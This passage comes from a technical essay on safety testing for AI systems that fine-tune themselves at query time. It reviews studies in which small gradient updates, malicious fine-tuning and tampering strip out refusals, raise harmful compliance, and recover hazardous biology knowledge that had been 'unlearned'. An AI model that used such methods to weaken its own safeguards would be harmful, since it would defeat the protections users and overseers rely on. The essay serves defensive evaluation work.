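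Step 5 includes both the original query and probes because they measure different things. In a product that adapts to each query, the user sees only the answer to that query, so the original query is the most direct test. Probes show whether the adaptation changed the model more broadly, which matters if the variant goes on to handle further questions. For example, a system that trains on a contract should still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The probe set also needs harmless requests, including some that sound alarming, because a variant can pass every safety test by refusing everything.

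Repeating over seeds takes a lot of compute, but results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that seeds can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on collections of everyday instructions. For each combination of model and data, they trained five copies that differed only in the random seed and gave each copy 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Typical differences were presumably smaller, since a score from 440 answers can be off by a couple of points by chance. The copies were trained on thousands of examples, far more than a query-time update uses.

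Retesting also matters because a model's score can vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed. Fraser and colleagues ran the same benchmark five times on each model and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. An evaluator who tests the base model and a variant once each could mistake this noise for an effect of adaptation.

The most efficient way to estimate the average is to give every run a new query and a new seed, because each run then captures both sources of variation. Running the same query with several seeds shows whether a user who gets a safe answer could get a dangerous one by trying again. It also helps trace a bad variant to its cause. If every seed produces a bad variant, the query is probably responsible.

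The control in step 8 shows how much worse the variants are than the base model, but not why. As a second control, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then trained it on those answers with the same procedure. The resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on human answers, and with one of the two question sets, the model became slightly safer after a single pass. The researchers conclude that most of the damage came from the new content rather than the training procedure. Evaluators could run the same comparison on an adapting system by also adapting it to text that the base model wrote.

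### How many variants, and how many probes for each?

An evaluator who can grade 1,000 answers could test ten variants with 100 probes each, or 100 variants with ten probes each. The second plan usually gives a much better estimate of the average, because answers from the same variant resemble one another, and each extra one adds less information than an answer from a new variant.

The size of the difference follows from a standard calculation. Let the average failure rate be μ and the standard deviation of p between variants be σ. With V variants and m probes each, drawn afresh for every variant, the standard error of the estimated average is

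√( σ²/V + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(V·m) )

The first term comes from differences between variants, and adding probes does nothing to reduce it. The second is ordinary sampling noise in the answers. With an average of 5% and a spread of 5 points between variants, σ² is 0.0025 and the top of the second term is 0.045. The results for several plans are:

| Variants | Probes for each | Graded answers | Standard error |
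|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 points |

The last plan uses 100 times the resources of the first but is barely more precise. Treating the first plan's 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small.

Adaptation also takes computing time, so using as few probes per variant as possible is not always best. If one adaptation takes as much computing time as k graded answers, using about √(18k) probes per variant reaches a given precision in the least computing time, where 18 is 0.045 divided by 0.0025. That is 30 probes when k is 50 and six when k is 2.

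Estimating the share of bad variants takes more probes per variant, because a single probe of each can't distinguish a system with a few terrible variants from one with a uniform low failure rate. Ten probes are enough to recognise a variant that fails 80% of the time when the others fail 1%, but too few to recognise one that fails 10% of the time, which would pass all ten in about 35% of tests. With 100 probes, it would nearly always stand out.

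Testing more variants also makes an evaluator more likely to find a bad one. If one variant in 100 is bad, a random sample of 10 will contain no bad ones about 90% of the time, a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. So an evaluator who tests 300 randomly chosen variants and finds no bad ones can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are bad.

A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100,000 bad variants a day for a hypothetical service that creates a variant for each of ten million daily queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require testing about three million variants and finding no bad ones. The limit is also higher within each type of query. If the 300 variants are split equally among ten types, each type has only 30, and even if none of those 30 is bad, the rate for that type could be as high as 9.5%.

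### When a model trains only on the request

The best evidence so far on how adaptation without hostile training data affects safety comes from Antonelli and colleagues. Part of their study used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with no text added to get around the model's refusals. For each request, the model took one, two, five or ten gradient steps on predicting the request's words, with no answers in the training data. It then answered the request ten times, and another model, Llama3 70B, judged whether each answer was harmful.

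For the eight-billion-weight version of Llama3, with all its weights open to change, the results were:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one harmful answer in ten | 2% | 0% | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| Harmful answers as a share of all answers | 0.4% | 0% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 9.2% |

Combining the two rows shows how concentrated the failures were. After two steps, 15.2% of 500 answers is 76 harmful answers, and all of them came from 12 of the 50 requests. Those 12 averaged about six harmful answers in ten and the other 38 produced none, so the overall rate of 15.2% describes almost none of the variants. If every variant had failed at that rate, about 81% of requests would have drawn at least one harmful answer. Some of the clustering may come from differences in how easy the requests are to answer, and some from chance in the adaptation. Antonelli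 and colleagues report no repeats with different adaptation seeds, so their figures don't show how much each contributed.

The rise from 2% is too large to be chance, and a similar rise appeared on a different set of 100 harmful requests, where the share went from 0% to 26%, 22% and 27% after two, five and ten steps. But the differences between two, five and ten steps mean little. On the set of 50 requests, the counts were 12, 10 and 11 out of 50, and a result of 24% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%.

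Step counts are also hard to compare because the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each model and step count, tuned on a different experiment that used harmful training data. For this Llama3 model, the rate was 0.0000075 in the one-step run and 0.00002 in the two-step run, so the jump from 0% to 24% may be due as much to the higher learning rate as to the extra step. With LoRA adapters, the share was 22% after two and five steps and only 2% after ten, but the ten-step run also had the lowest learning rate.

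Other small models followed no single pattern. With LoRA, Qwen2.5 7B went from 2% before adaptation to 38% after one step, then fell to 4% after five. Antonelli and colleagues report that the average share across the seven models they tested with LoRA rose from 4% to 17%, but the 17% uses each model's highest result across the four step counts. With the same step count for every model, the average is between about 6% and 13%. The 17% is a reasonable estimate of how bad a poor choice of settings could be, but a customer of a system with fixed settings should expect something nearer the lower range.

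The larger models changed little on these requests. Llama3 70B went from 4% to between 4% and 8%, and Qwen3 32B stayed at 2% or below. The tests on these models used only LoRA, with settings taken from smaller models, and Antonelli and colleagues say that tuning the settings separately might have had more effect. A result of zero in 50 is also weak evidence that the true rate is low, since a true rate of nearly 6% would produce it one time in 20.

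The type of request made a large difference. Antonelli and colleagues ran the same test on 48 requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. Gemma 7B, with all its weights open to change, had risen from 10% to 18% after one step on the AdvBench requests, but it rose from 6% to 75% on the weapons and drugs requests. Qwen3 32B, which had hardly changed on AdvBench, rose from 10% to between 21% and 25%, although that is only an increase from 5 requests to 10 or 12. Llama3 70B stayed at 2% or below on the weapons and drugs requests. An evaluator who sampled only general harmful requests would have judged Gemma much safer than it was, which is a strong reason to sort requests by type.

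Sometimes further adaptation undid the harm. Qwen3 8B with LoRA gave harmful answers to 19% of the weapons and drugs requests before adaptation, 85% after one step, 21% after two, and none after five or ten. An evaluator who tested only one step count could have concluded that adaptation was very dangerous or that it made the model safer. The learning rates changed too, so the experiment doesn't show which setting caused the differences.

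Adaptation also made some models refuse fewer harmless requests. The eight-billion-weight Llama3 refused 30% of a set of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics before adaptation, and 9% after five adaptation steps on the words of each request. This is an improvement for users with innocent questions. But together with the rise in harmful answers, it suggests that the model became more willing to comply in general, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

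Antonelli and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, and neither model gave a harmful answer after five or ten steps on the request alone. For Qwen3 8B, this fits their local runs, where only 2% of the AdvBench requests drew a harmful answer at those step counts and the largest effect, 16%, came after a single step. Tinker also lets customers control fewer settings, so the learning rule was not quite the same. The results are reassuring for these two models under one set of settings, but they are weak evidence about other learning rules that a customer could build on the service.

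### Separating harmful answers from broken ones

Gradient steps on a single prompt can damage a model so badly that it stops making sense. It may repeat a phrase endlessly, copy the request back or write an empty numbered list. Such output is useless to someone who wants to do harm, but language models used as judges often mark it as harmful. Many broken outputs start with a willing phrase such as "Sure, here is", which seems to mislead the judges.

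Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge on a public benchmark for judges, a set of 300 answers labelled by people, and it agreed with 91% of the labels. They then added 50 broken outputs from their own experiments, none with any harmful content. The judge marked all 50 as harmful, which lowered its accuracy to 78%.

They tried adding a check for whether an answer was a real answer at all, and counted an output as harmful only if it passed the check and the judge also called it unsafe. The check accepts refusals, since a refusal is a coherent answer. Results on the 350 answers were:

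| Check for broken output | Judge's accuracy | Broken outputs still marked as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 50 |
| Simple rules for repetition, copying and similar faults | 90.9% | 5 |
| A language model, first version | 88.0% | 0 |
| A language model, told that some answers are cut short | 92.3% | 0 |

The simple rules missed five tidy-looking outputs that had unfilled placeholders instead of content. The first language-model check caught these but also rejected genuine answers, because the benchmark cuts every answer off at 150 tokens and the check treated some of the shortened ones as broken. Changing the check's instructions fixed this. Antonelli and colleagues used this kind of language-model check for all the harmful-answer figures above.

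The score rose to 92.3% because the 50 added outputs had become easy to judge, not because the judge got better at its main task. It still made the same 27 mistakes on the original 300 answers, 21 of them harmless answers that it called harmful. The 13-point drop also depends on the share of broken outputs, which was one in seven in the enlarged set. If half the outputs were broken, the drop would be much larger.

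If a judge wrongly flags broken outputs as unsafe, comparing the adapted variants with the base model does not remove the error. Broken outputs come mainly from the variants, so the false alarms look like a loss of safety. The comparison does cancel much of the error when a judge wrongly flags a steady share of ordinary answers, because those mistakes affect both the base model and the variants.

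If evaluators count broken outputs as safe, a variant that produces only nonsense gets a perfect safety score. When harmful answers fall after more gradient steps, as they did for Qwen2.5 7B, evaluators can't tell from the harmful-answer rate alone whether the model has recovered its refusals or stopped working. They should report the shares of harmful answers, refusals and broken outputs separately for each number of steps.

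Judges also make mistakes, which matter more when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are actually harmful, and a judge catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured rate will be 5.9%, and about five out of six flagged answers will be harmless. If only a few hundred answers are flagged, people can read them all.

Recording only whether a model complied with a request also doesn't show how harmful its answer was. Fraser and colleagues took the hate-speech answers that their judge had counted as complying and scored them with Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. For Mistral, fine-tuning on the Dolly instructions raised the average score, the highest scores and the spread. Some answers were extremely toxic even though the average was still around 0.3. The Llama model complied with more requests after fine-tuning, but the toxicity of its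 answers changed much less. In one of their examples, an answer that the judge had counted as a failure was essentially harmless.

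## How much ability can adaptation add?

Developers of large models commonly set danger thresholds, levels of ability above which they promise stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Evaluators test whether a model exceeds a threshold, usually using a fixed snapshot of the model. If a system adapts during use, its base model can score below the threshold while variants made from it score above.

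In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write a fast program for a calculation that the protein-folding system AlphaFold relies on. The best human entry in a public competition took 1,371 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 processor. With frozen weights, the model's best program took 2,061 microseconds, although the model had 25,600 attempts and could build on earlier ones. When the model also trained on its attempts, its best program took 1,203 microseconds. If the threshold had been "faster than the best human", a test of the frozen model would have put it well short, even with that many attempts.

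Researchers have mostly measured the gains from adaptation on puzzles, mathematics, code and factual questions, so it is uncertain how much a given model would improve at a dangerous skill.

### Small models on puzzles and facts

Much of the early evidence comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles, which demonstrate each task with pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, called test-time training a dominant approach among entries built on language models.

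Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started from an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model that they had trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind. The model solved 18.3% of 400 public puzzles when frozen and 47.1% with adaptation. Their learning rule makes practice puzzles with known answers by hiding one demonstration at a time and having the model predict it from the others. It makes more by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids, then trains a fresh LoRA adapter for each original puzzle. The adapted variant answers several transformed copies of the real question, and a vote picks the two answers that the benchmark allows.

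The gain from adaptation depends heavily on the details of the rule. In tests on a one-billion-weight model, leaving out the transformations cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%, and training on each demonstration separately, without the others as context, cut it by 38%. An evaluator who ran a simplified copy of the rule could have missed much of the gain.

Stronger models have since beaten these scores. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% in the same comparison, and by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the benchmark (*Claude Opus 5*). The older results still show what adaptation adds to a small model.

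Adaptation can add a lot of ability, even to a model that has learnt nothing beforehand. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) studied two tiny puzzle-solving networks, VARC with 18 million weights and TRM with 7 million. Starting from random weights and training only on the demonstrations of the puzzle it was solving, VARC solved up to 35.5% of 400 puzzles. Training on other puzzles beforehand raised its best score only to 40.0%. TRM depended far more on earlier training, which raised its score from 19.6% to 37.5%.

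In another approach, the model writes its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-weight model write down implications of a short passage, trained it on those notes, and then asked it questions with the passage removed. The base model answered 32.7% correctly. Training on the raw passage raised the score only to 33.5%, but training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning to make the notes more useful, the score reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The same base model, given the same passage, gained from about one to 14 points depending on the learning rule.

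Their other headline result needs more caution. A one-billion-weight model went from 0% to 72.5% on ARC puzzles by choosing its own transformations and training settings. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the best known adaptation settings. The 72.5% therefore measures how often the model chose workable settings, not a general gain in puzzle-solving.

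*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-modifying system could in principle run any code, including code that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. But both studies let the model choose only training data and settings, so the gains they measured may understate what a system with wider permissions could achieve.

### Training on one hard problem

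TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, devotes each run to a single problem whose solutions a program can score. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, the program scores them, and the system takes one gradient step on an adapter. New attempts start from earlier solutions, mostly good ones but also some less explored ones. A run costs about $500 on Tinker, a fine-tuning service.

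TTT-Discover's training favours rare successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights attempts roughly by their scores, so an attempt that scores 0.55 counts only a little more than one that scores 0.50. TTT-Discover instead weights an attempt with score R in proportion to e^(βR), so with β at 50, the better attempt counts about 12 times as much. This suits a problem where one excellent answer is enough and the average doesn't matter.

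The researchers gave the frozen model 25,600 independent attempts at each of these problems and kept the best:

| Problem | Frozen model | Adapting system | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program speed on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| Bound for Erdős' overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
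| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher is better) | 554,171 | 567,062 | 566,997 |
| Programming contest on production planning (higher is better) | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 | 848,373,282 |
| Removing noise from gene data (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The adapting system beat the frozen model in every row, but by very different amounts. It missed the record on the second inequality. On another programming task, for AMD processors, its programs were clearly faster than the frozen model's but not significantly better than the best human entry.

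The frozen model in this table had a handicap, because it started every attempt from nothing. To separate learning from search, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the H100 task four ways with the same number of attempts. (These are their own timings, which differ slightly from the contest's official ones.)

| Best program, microseconds | Each attempt starts fresh | Attempts build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
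| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained on the attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Search alone closed about 79% of the gap between the worst and best results. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but adding it to search cut the time by a further 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

### Several adapters for one question

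Khan and colleagues' hypernetwork can draw several adapters for one question, so a system can spend extra computing power on trying different models instead of drawing more answers from one. Khan and colleagues compared the two, taking a majority vote each time. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, for the design in which the hypernetwork writes the adapter directly, was:

| Model | Where the answers come from | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers |
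|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | One adapter | 41.4% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | A new adapter for each | 50.4% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | One adapter | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | A new adapter for each | 61.0% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | One adapter | 21.1% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | A new adapter for each | 24.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% |

Drawing 32 answers instead of one added between 6 and 16 points with either method. At 32 answers, the choice of method changed the score by about three points at most, and for Qwen3-4B the single adapter scored higher. In the other design, which blends reference adapters, sampling several adapters also scored lower than using a single adapter for both Qwen models at 32 answers.

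The differences are larger in individual subjects than in the averages. For Qwen3-1.7B at 32 answers, using a new adapter for each answer raised the score on school mathematics problems from 61.2% to 74.0% and on medical questions from 36.8% to 42.8%. It lowered the score on coding from 73.8% to 70.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 30.8% to 25.8%. Every system in the comparison had trained on the same examples, so the table doesn't show how much any of them improved on the original Qwen or Gemma model.

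### Could prompting or longer reasoning do the same?

There is decent evidence that a careful test of the frozen model would find most of this ability anyway. The ARC scores of o3 and later models are far higher than any that Akyürek and colleagues got from adaptation. Zweiger and colleagues chose their passages because the base model could already understand them with the text in its prompt, so training recovered only what a longer prompt would have supplied. On the H100 task, search with frozen weights produced most of the improvement. On Erdős' problem, the frozen model's best attempt even beat the record held by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for the same kind of search.

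Some of the apparent gains also come from weak comparisons. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and logic tasks, Akyürek and colleagues' adapted model scored 57.8%, compared with 50.5% for a frozen model given the same ten examples. Neither model reasoned step by step, so the gain could shrink or vanish against a model that did.

The best evidence against the sceptic is TTT-Discover. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set gpt-oss-120b to its highest reasoning effort both with and without adaptation, so the gains from adaptation come on top of those from long reasoning. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that searches with a frozen model, with the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve nearly matched the adapting system on the gene data, scoring 0.70 against 0.71, but did clearly worse on the three mathematics problems. Its prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off,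 so a better-built search might have closed some of the gap.

I think this evidence should make evaluators cautious. Good search with frozen weights recovers much of the gain from adaptation, and sometimes nearly all of it, but the remainder can be what takes a result past the threshold, as it did on the H100 task. We don't know how much adaptation would add to the strongest current models, since none of these studies used one as the base model.

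### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison gives the adapting model and the frozen model the same computing budget, including gradient steps, attempts and scoring. On the larger of Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's budgets, VARC uses about 29 minutes of processor time on each puzzle. At 50 tokens a second, a language model could write roughly 86,000 tokens of reasoning in that time. An evaluator should let the frozen model use its budget however works best, whether through longer reasoning, more attempts with a vote, or search that builds on earlier attempts. TTT-Discover's comparison gave both models the same number of attempts but did not give the frozen model extra computation to match the gradient steps, which slightly favours adaptation.

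Test answers must also stay out of the adaptation data. The most obvious leak occurs when a test question appears in the training set. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the public ARC puzzles may have been in their models' training data, and they tuned their settings on 80 of those puzzles. Their best combined system scored about 62% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on a hidden set. They suggest that the gap may arise because the hidden puzzles differ more from the training material, but leakage could also have contributed.

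With reinforcement learning, a scorer that checks each attempt against the answer key can leak answers too, because the model can learn them from the scores alone. The evaluator should allow only the feedback that a real user would have, and mark the final answer with something the system never saw. In the gene-data experiment, the model trained on cells from the pancreas, and the reported results came from two other datasets. Khan and colleagues used a similar split. They averaged the adapters produced for half of a benchmark's questions, without using any answers, and tested the result on the other half.

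If the product draws several adapters, the evaluator should score the whole set as one system. The right score depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. In one of VARC's settings, the most common answer was right for 35.9% of puzzles, one of the top two was right for 39.4%, and the correct grid appeared somewhere among the candidates for 50.0%. The first figure roughly reflects how often a student who needs one answer would get the right one. The last better reflects the danger from someone writing an attack program, who can run every candidate and keep the one that works. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, 32 attempts give at least one success about 81% of the time.

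Evaluators also need to report gains separately for each subject, because a danger threshold usually concerns one kind of skill. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard rose seven points on average, but some tasks, including matching brackets and a joke-recognition task, gained 20 to 50 points, while the score for evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. TTT-Discover needs a score that improves gradually and that a program can compute. Adaptation therefore seems more likely to improve dangerous skills that can be scored this way, such as making a software attack more reliable, than skills that need slow laboratory work to check, though these studies tested neither.

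### What happens to limits on size and training compute

Regulators and developers sometimes use a model's size or training compute to estimate its ability, since both are known before anyone runs a test. Adaptation makes these estimates less reliable. Akyürek and colleagues' one-billion-weight and three-billion-weight models solved the same number of puzzles in an 80-puzzle test after adaptation, although the larger one had done better before. In TTT-Discover, an adapting model with eight billion weights beat the frozen gpt-oss-120b on both autocorrelation inequalities with the same number of attempts, but lost to it on Erdős' problem. The smaller model could build on its earlier attempts and the larger one couldn't, so search probably accounts for part of the smaller model's advantage on the inequalities.

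The learning rule may have weights of its own, which a limit on model size could fail to count. Khan and colleagues' blended design for the one-billion-weight Gemma model adds about 343 million weights in the hypernetwork and its bank of reference adapters.

Training compute is harder to count. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used 86.5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for one of VARC's pretraining runs. Adapting the result to 400 puzzles with a large compute budget took about 190 more, or roughly half a GPU-hour per puzzle. If a regulator adds up every adaptation, any popular service will eventually cross any limit, even though transient adapters never combine what they learn. If the regulator counts only one adaptation, the total rises by less than 1%, yet VARC's results from random weights show how much ability can come from that stage. Neither total tracks ability well, but a compute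 limit can still serve as a trigger for testing, provided that the test runs the learning rule at the largest compute budget a customer can buy.

### A curve instead of one score

The result of such a test is a curve of ability against adaptation budget. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's study supplies two points on several of these curves. The table gives the share of puzzles solved when each network trained on 51 versions of every puzzle:

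| Network | Earlier training | Small budget | Large budget | Processor time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | None | 26.1% | 34.4% | 112 s, then 1,717 s |
| VARC | On other puzzles | 34.9% | 39.4% | 112 s, then 1,717 s |
| TRM | None | 2.4% | 10.4% | 88 s, then 1,338 s |
| TRM | On other puzzles | 28.0% | 33.0% | 88 s, then 1,338 s |

Across all their settings, the larger budget used more than ten times the compute and had a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It scored higher in all 20 comparisons, which is more convincing than any single gain, since they ran each setting once and a score from 400 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.4 points. But two budgets aren't enough to show whether the curve is flattening. A tester needs at least four or five, spaced by equal multiples, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds per query.

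At each budget, the tester should try several settings and plot the best result, because poor settings can make a model look less able than it is. With the small budget and no earlier training, VARC solved 26.1% of puzzles when it saw 51 versions of each many times, but only 16.1% when it saw 1,001 versions of each a few times. The tester should choose the settings using separate practice questions, to avoid picking the luckiest result on the test itself.

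The same graph should also show the danger threshold and the frozen model's results when it spends the same budget on reasoning and search. If both curves cross the threshold at about the same budget, adaptation hasn't changed the conclusion. If only the adapting system crosses it, the developer can cap the budget below the crossing point, with some margin for error. The cap also needs to cover repeat purchases, since a customer could start each run from the best solution of the previous one. Unrestricted fine-tuning of the base model gives a rough upper limit on how much ability adaptation can add.

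## How can the worst adaptation be searched for?

Evaluators have to search for the worst variant deliberately, because a random sample will usually miss a query that only one user in a million sends. They run the learning rule on many combinations of inputs, random seeds and settings, and test the resulting variants.

### One search around another

Let p(θ′) be the share of probes that an adapted variant θ′ fails. The tester is looking for

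worst case = max over D and λ of p(T(θ, D; λ))

The maximum is taken over all the adaptation data D and settings λ, including the random seed, that a user could bring about, so the tester has to write down that range first. If a product fixes the learning rate and number of steps, the tester only has to search over the input and the seed, while a fine-tuning service lets users vary nearly everything.

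An outer search proposes an input, a seed and settings, and an inner run of the learning rule uses them to produce a variant of the model. The variant answers the probes, and its score helps the outer search choose what to try next. Testers can't save money by scoring the base model instead, because its answers don't show how it will behave after an update.

The search takes a lot of computation because the model must be adapted and probed separately for every candidate. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 inputs with five seeds and 12 settings each, for a total of 60,000 variants. If one adaptation takes five seconds of processor time and each of 50 probes takes two seconds to answer and grade, the search takes 1,750 processor-hours. Trying the 1,000 inputs once each on a frozen model, at two seconds each, would take 33 minutes. Most testers could not afford the search with an expensive learning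 rule. For example, running TTT-Discover once on each of 1,000 problems would cost half a million dollars.

The tester can save time by first screening the 60,000 variants with five probes each instead of 50, which takes 250 hours. The tester saves the adapters of the worst 600 and gives each of them 100 fresh probes, which takes another 33 hours. A variant that fails 80% of its probes would almost certainly be among those 600. One that fails 10% would pass all five screening probes 59% of the time, and the tester would then probably not test it further.

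Any such search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because an untried combination may be worse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same point about ordinary prompt-based tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, noting that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Adaptation data can run to thousands of tokens, which allows far more combinations. If a search finds a variant that fails 60% of its probes, the system can fail that badly. But if a search finds nothing above 3%, readers can't conclude much without knowing how thoroughly the tester looked. Testers should report the number of runs, the range they covered and how the highest failure rate found so far rose during the search. If it was still rising at the end, the search stopped too early.

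The worst score can also be a fluke. If 100 variants each have a true failure rate of 5% and answer 20 probes, there is an 80% chance that at least one will fail four or more, for a measured failure rate of at least 20%. The tester should retest the worst variant on fresh probes and report only the second result.

### Sweeping the settings

Settings are the easiest part of the outer search because most of them are numbers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a thorough sweep for open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. It put 21 models through nine kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmful data, and ran an automatic search of 40 trials over the settings for each pair of model and tampering method, for a total of 7,560 trials. For each pair, it kept the trial whose answers were most harmful, scored from 0 to 1. The worst score was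 above 0.74 for every model, including five that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

They rejected any trial that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than 10%. Without that cap, the search favoured models that the judge rated very harmful but that had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous. Loosening the cap from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores further, with large jumps for two of the small Qwen models. The main measure of harm had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with three other measures, so the worst variant by one measure may not be the worst by another.

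Hossain and colleagues also report each model's maximum over the malicious attacks, which shows the greatest danger, and its average, which gives some idea of how much an attacker would need to search. Both numbers would be useful for an adapting system too, since a failure that appears at only one unusual setting is less likely to reach a customer than one that appears at most settings.

For a product that adapts in use, the tester should sweep only the settings that a user can reach. On a service like Tinker, five learning rates, four step counts and three adapter sizes make 60 combinations. Testing only the extremes can miss the worst setting, because harm can rise and then fall with more steps, as it did for Qwen3 8B.

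It also matters who runs the sweep. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred. Developers who search for failures in their own product have an obvious reason to stop early, and part of the difference probably comes from settings they never tried.

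### Searching over inputs

Documents cannot be laid out on an evenly spaced grid, so testers have to use early results to decide where to search next. A reasonable start is the random sample they drew to estimate the average failure rate. If several of its worst variants came from medical letters, they can collect more medical letters, adapt the model to each, and then look for more documents like the ones that produced the worst results.

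Rerunning the worst few inputs with new seeds takes little extra compute. Searching for the most harmful combination of several training examples is much harder, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Antonelli and colleagues call that joint search intractable and drew their sets of five examples at random, so even their highest failure rates may be below the worst case. Outsiders can also write inputs designed to make the learning step go wrong, so a search should include such inputs wherever outsiders can reach the system.

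### Unrestricted fine-tuning as a stand-in

The developer can give the tester the weights and permission to train them in any way, rather than searching through everything that users might do. If the model stays below a danger threshold even then, the details of the product's learning rule hardly matter. Che and colleagues compare this to the safety engineering principle that a building must withstand several times its expected load.

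They tested the idea on 65 copies of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Researchers had trained the copies, using eight different methods, to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. Che and colleagues then tried to bring the knowledge back, either by searching for prompts (five methods) or by changing the model itself (six methods, including fine-tuning). The scores below are the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model answered correctly, and guessing scores about 25%:

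| Forgetting method | Before any attempt | After the best prompt search | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, the model still held most of the knowledge, but a tester who only searched for prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it had been removed. TAR looks like the exception, but that model had also lost most of its usefulness, as its score for ordinary conversation had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12.

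Every fine-tuning run used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Test-time training uses similar numbers of steps and examples, although these runs trained on biology papers and a product would train on whatever its users supply. Changing the model also took less computation than the best prompt searches. Che and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from one small model family.

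*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried the same approach at full scale on gpt-oss-120b, the open model that TTT-Discover later used, before publishing its weights. The testers acted as an attacker with technical skill, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability held up.

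The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised with a web browser on a mix of public, in-house and artificial questions. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The researchers blocked websites that hold solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

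The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Tuning improved the model a lot on the biology tests. The released version scored zero on one set of long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The tuned version still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four in-house tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

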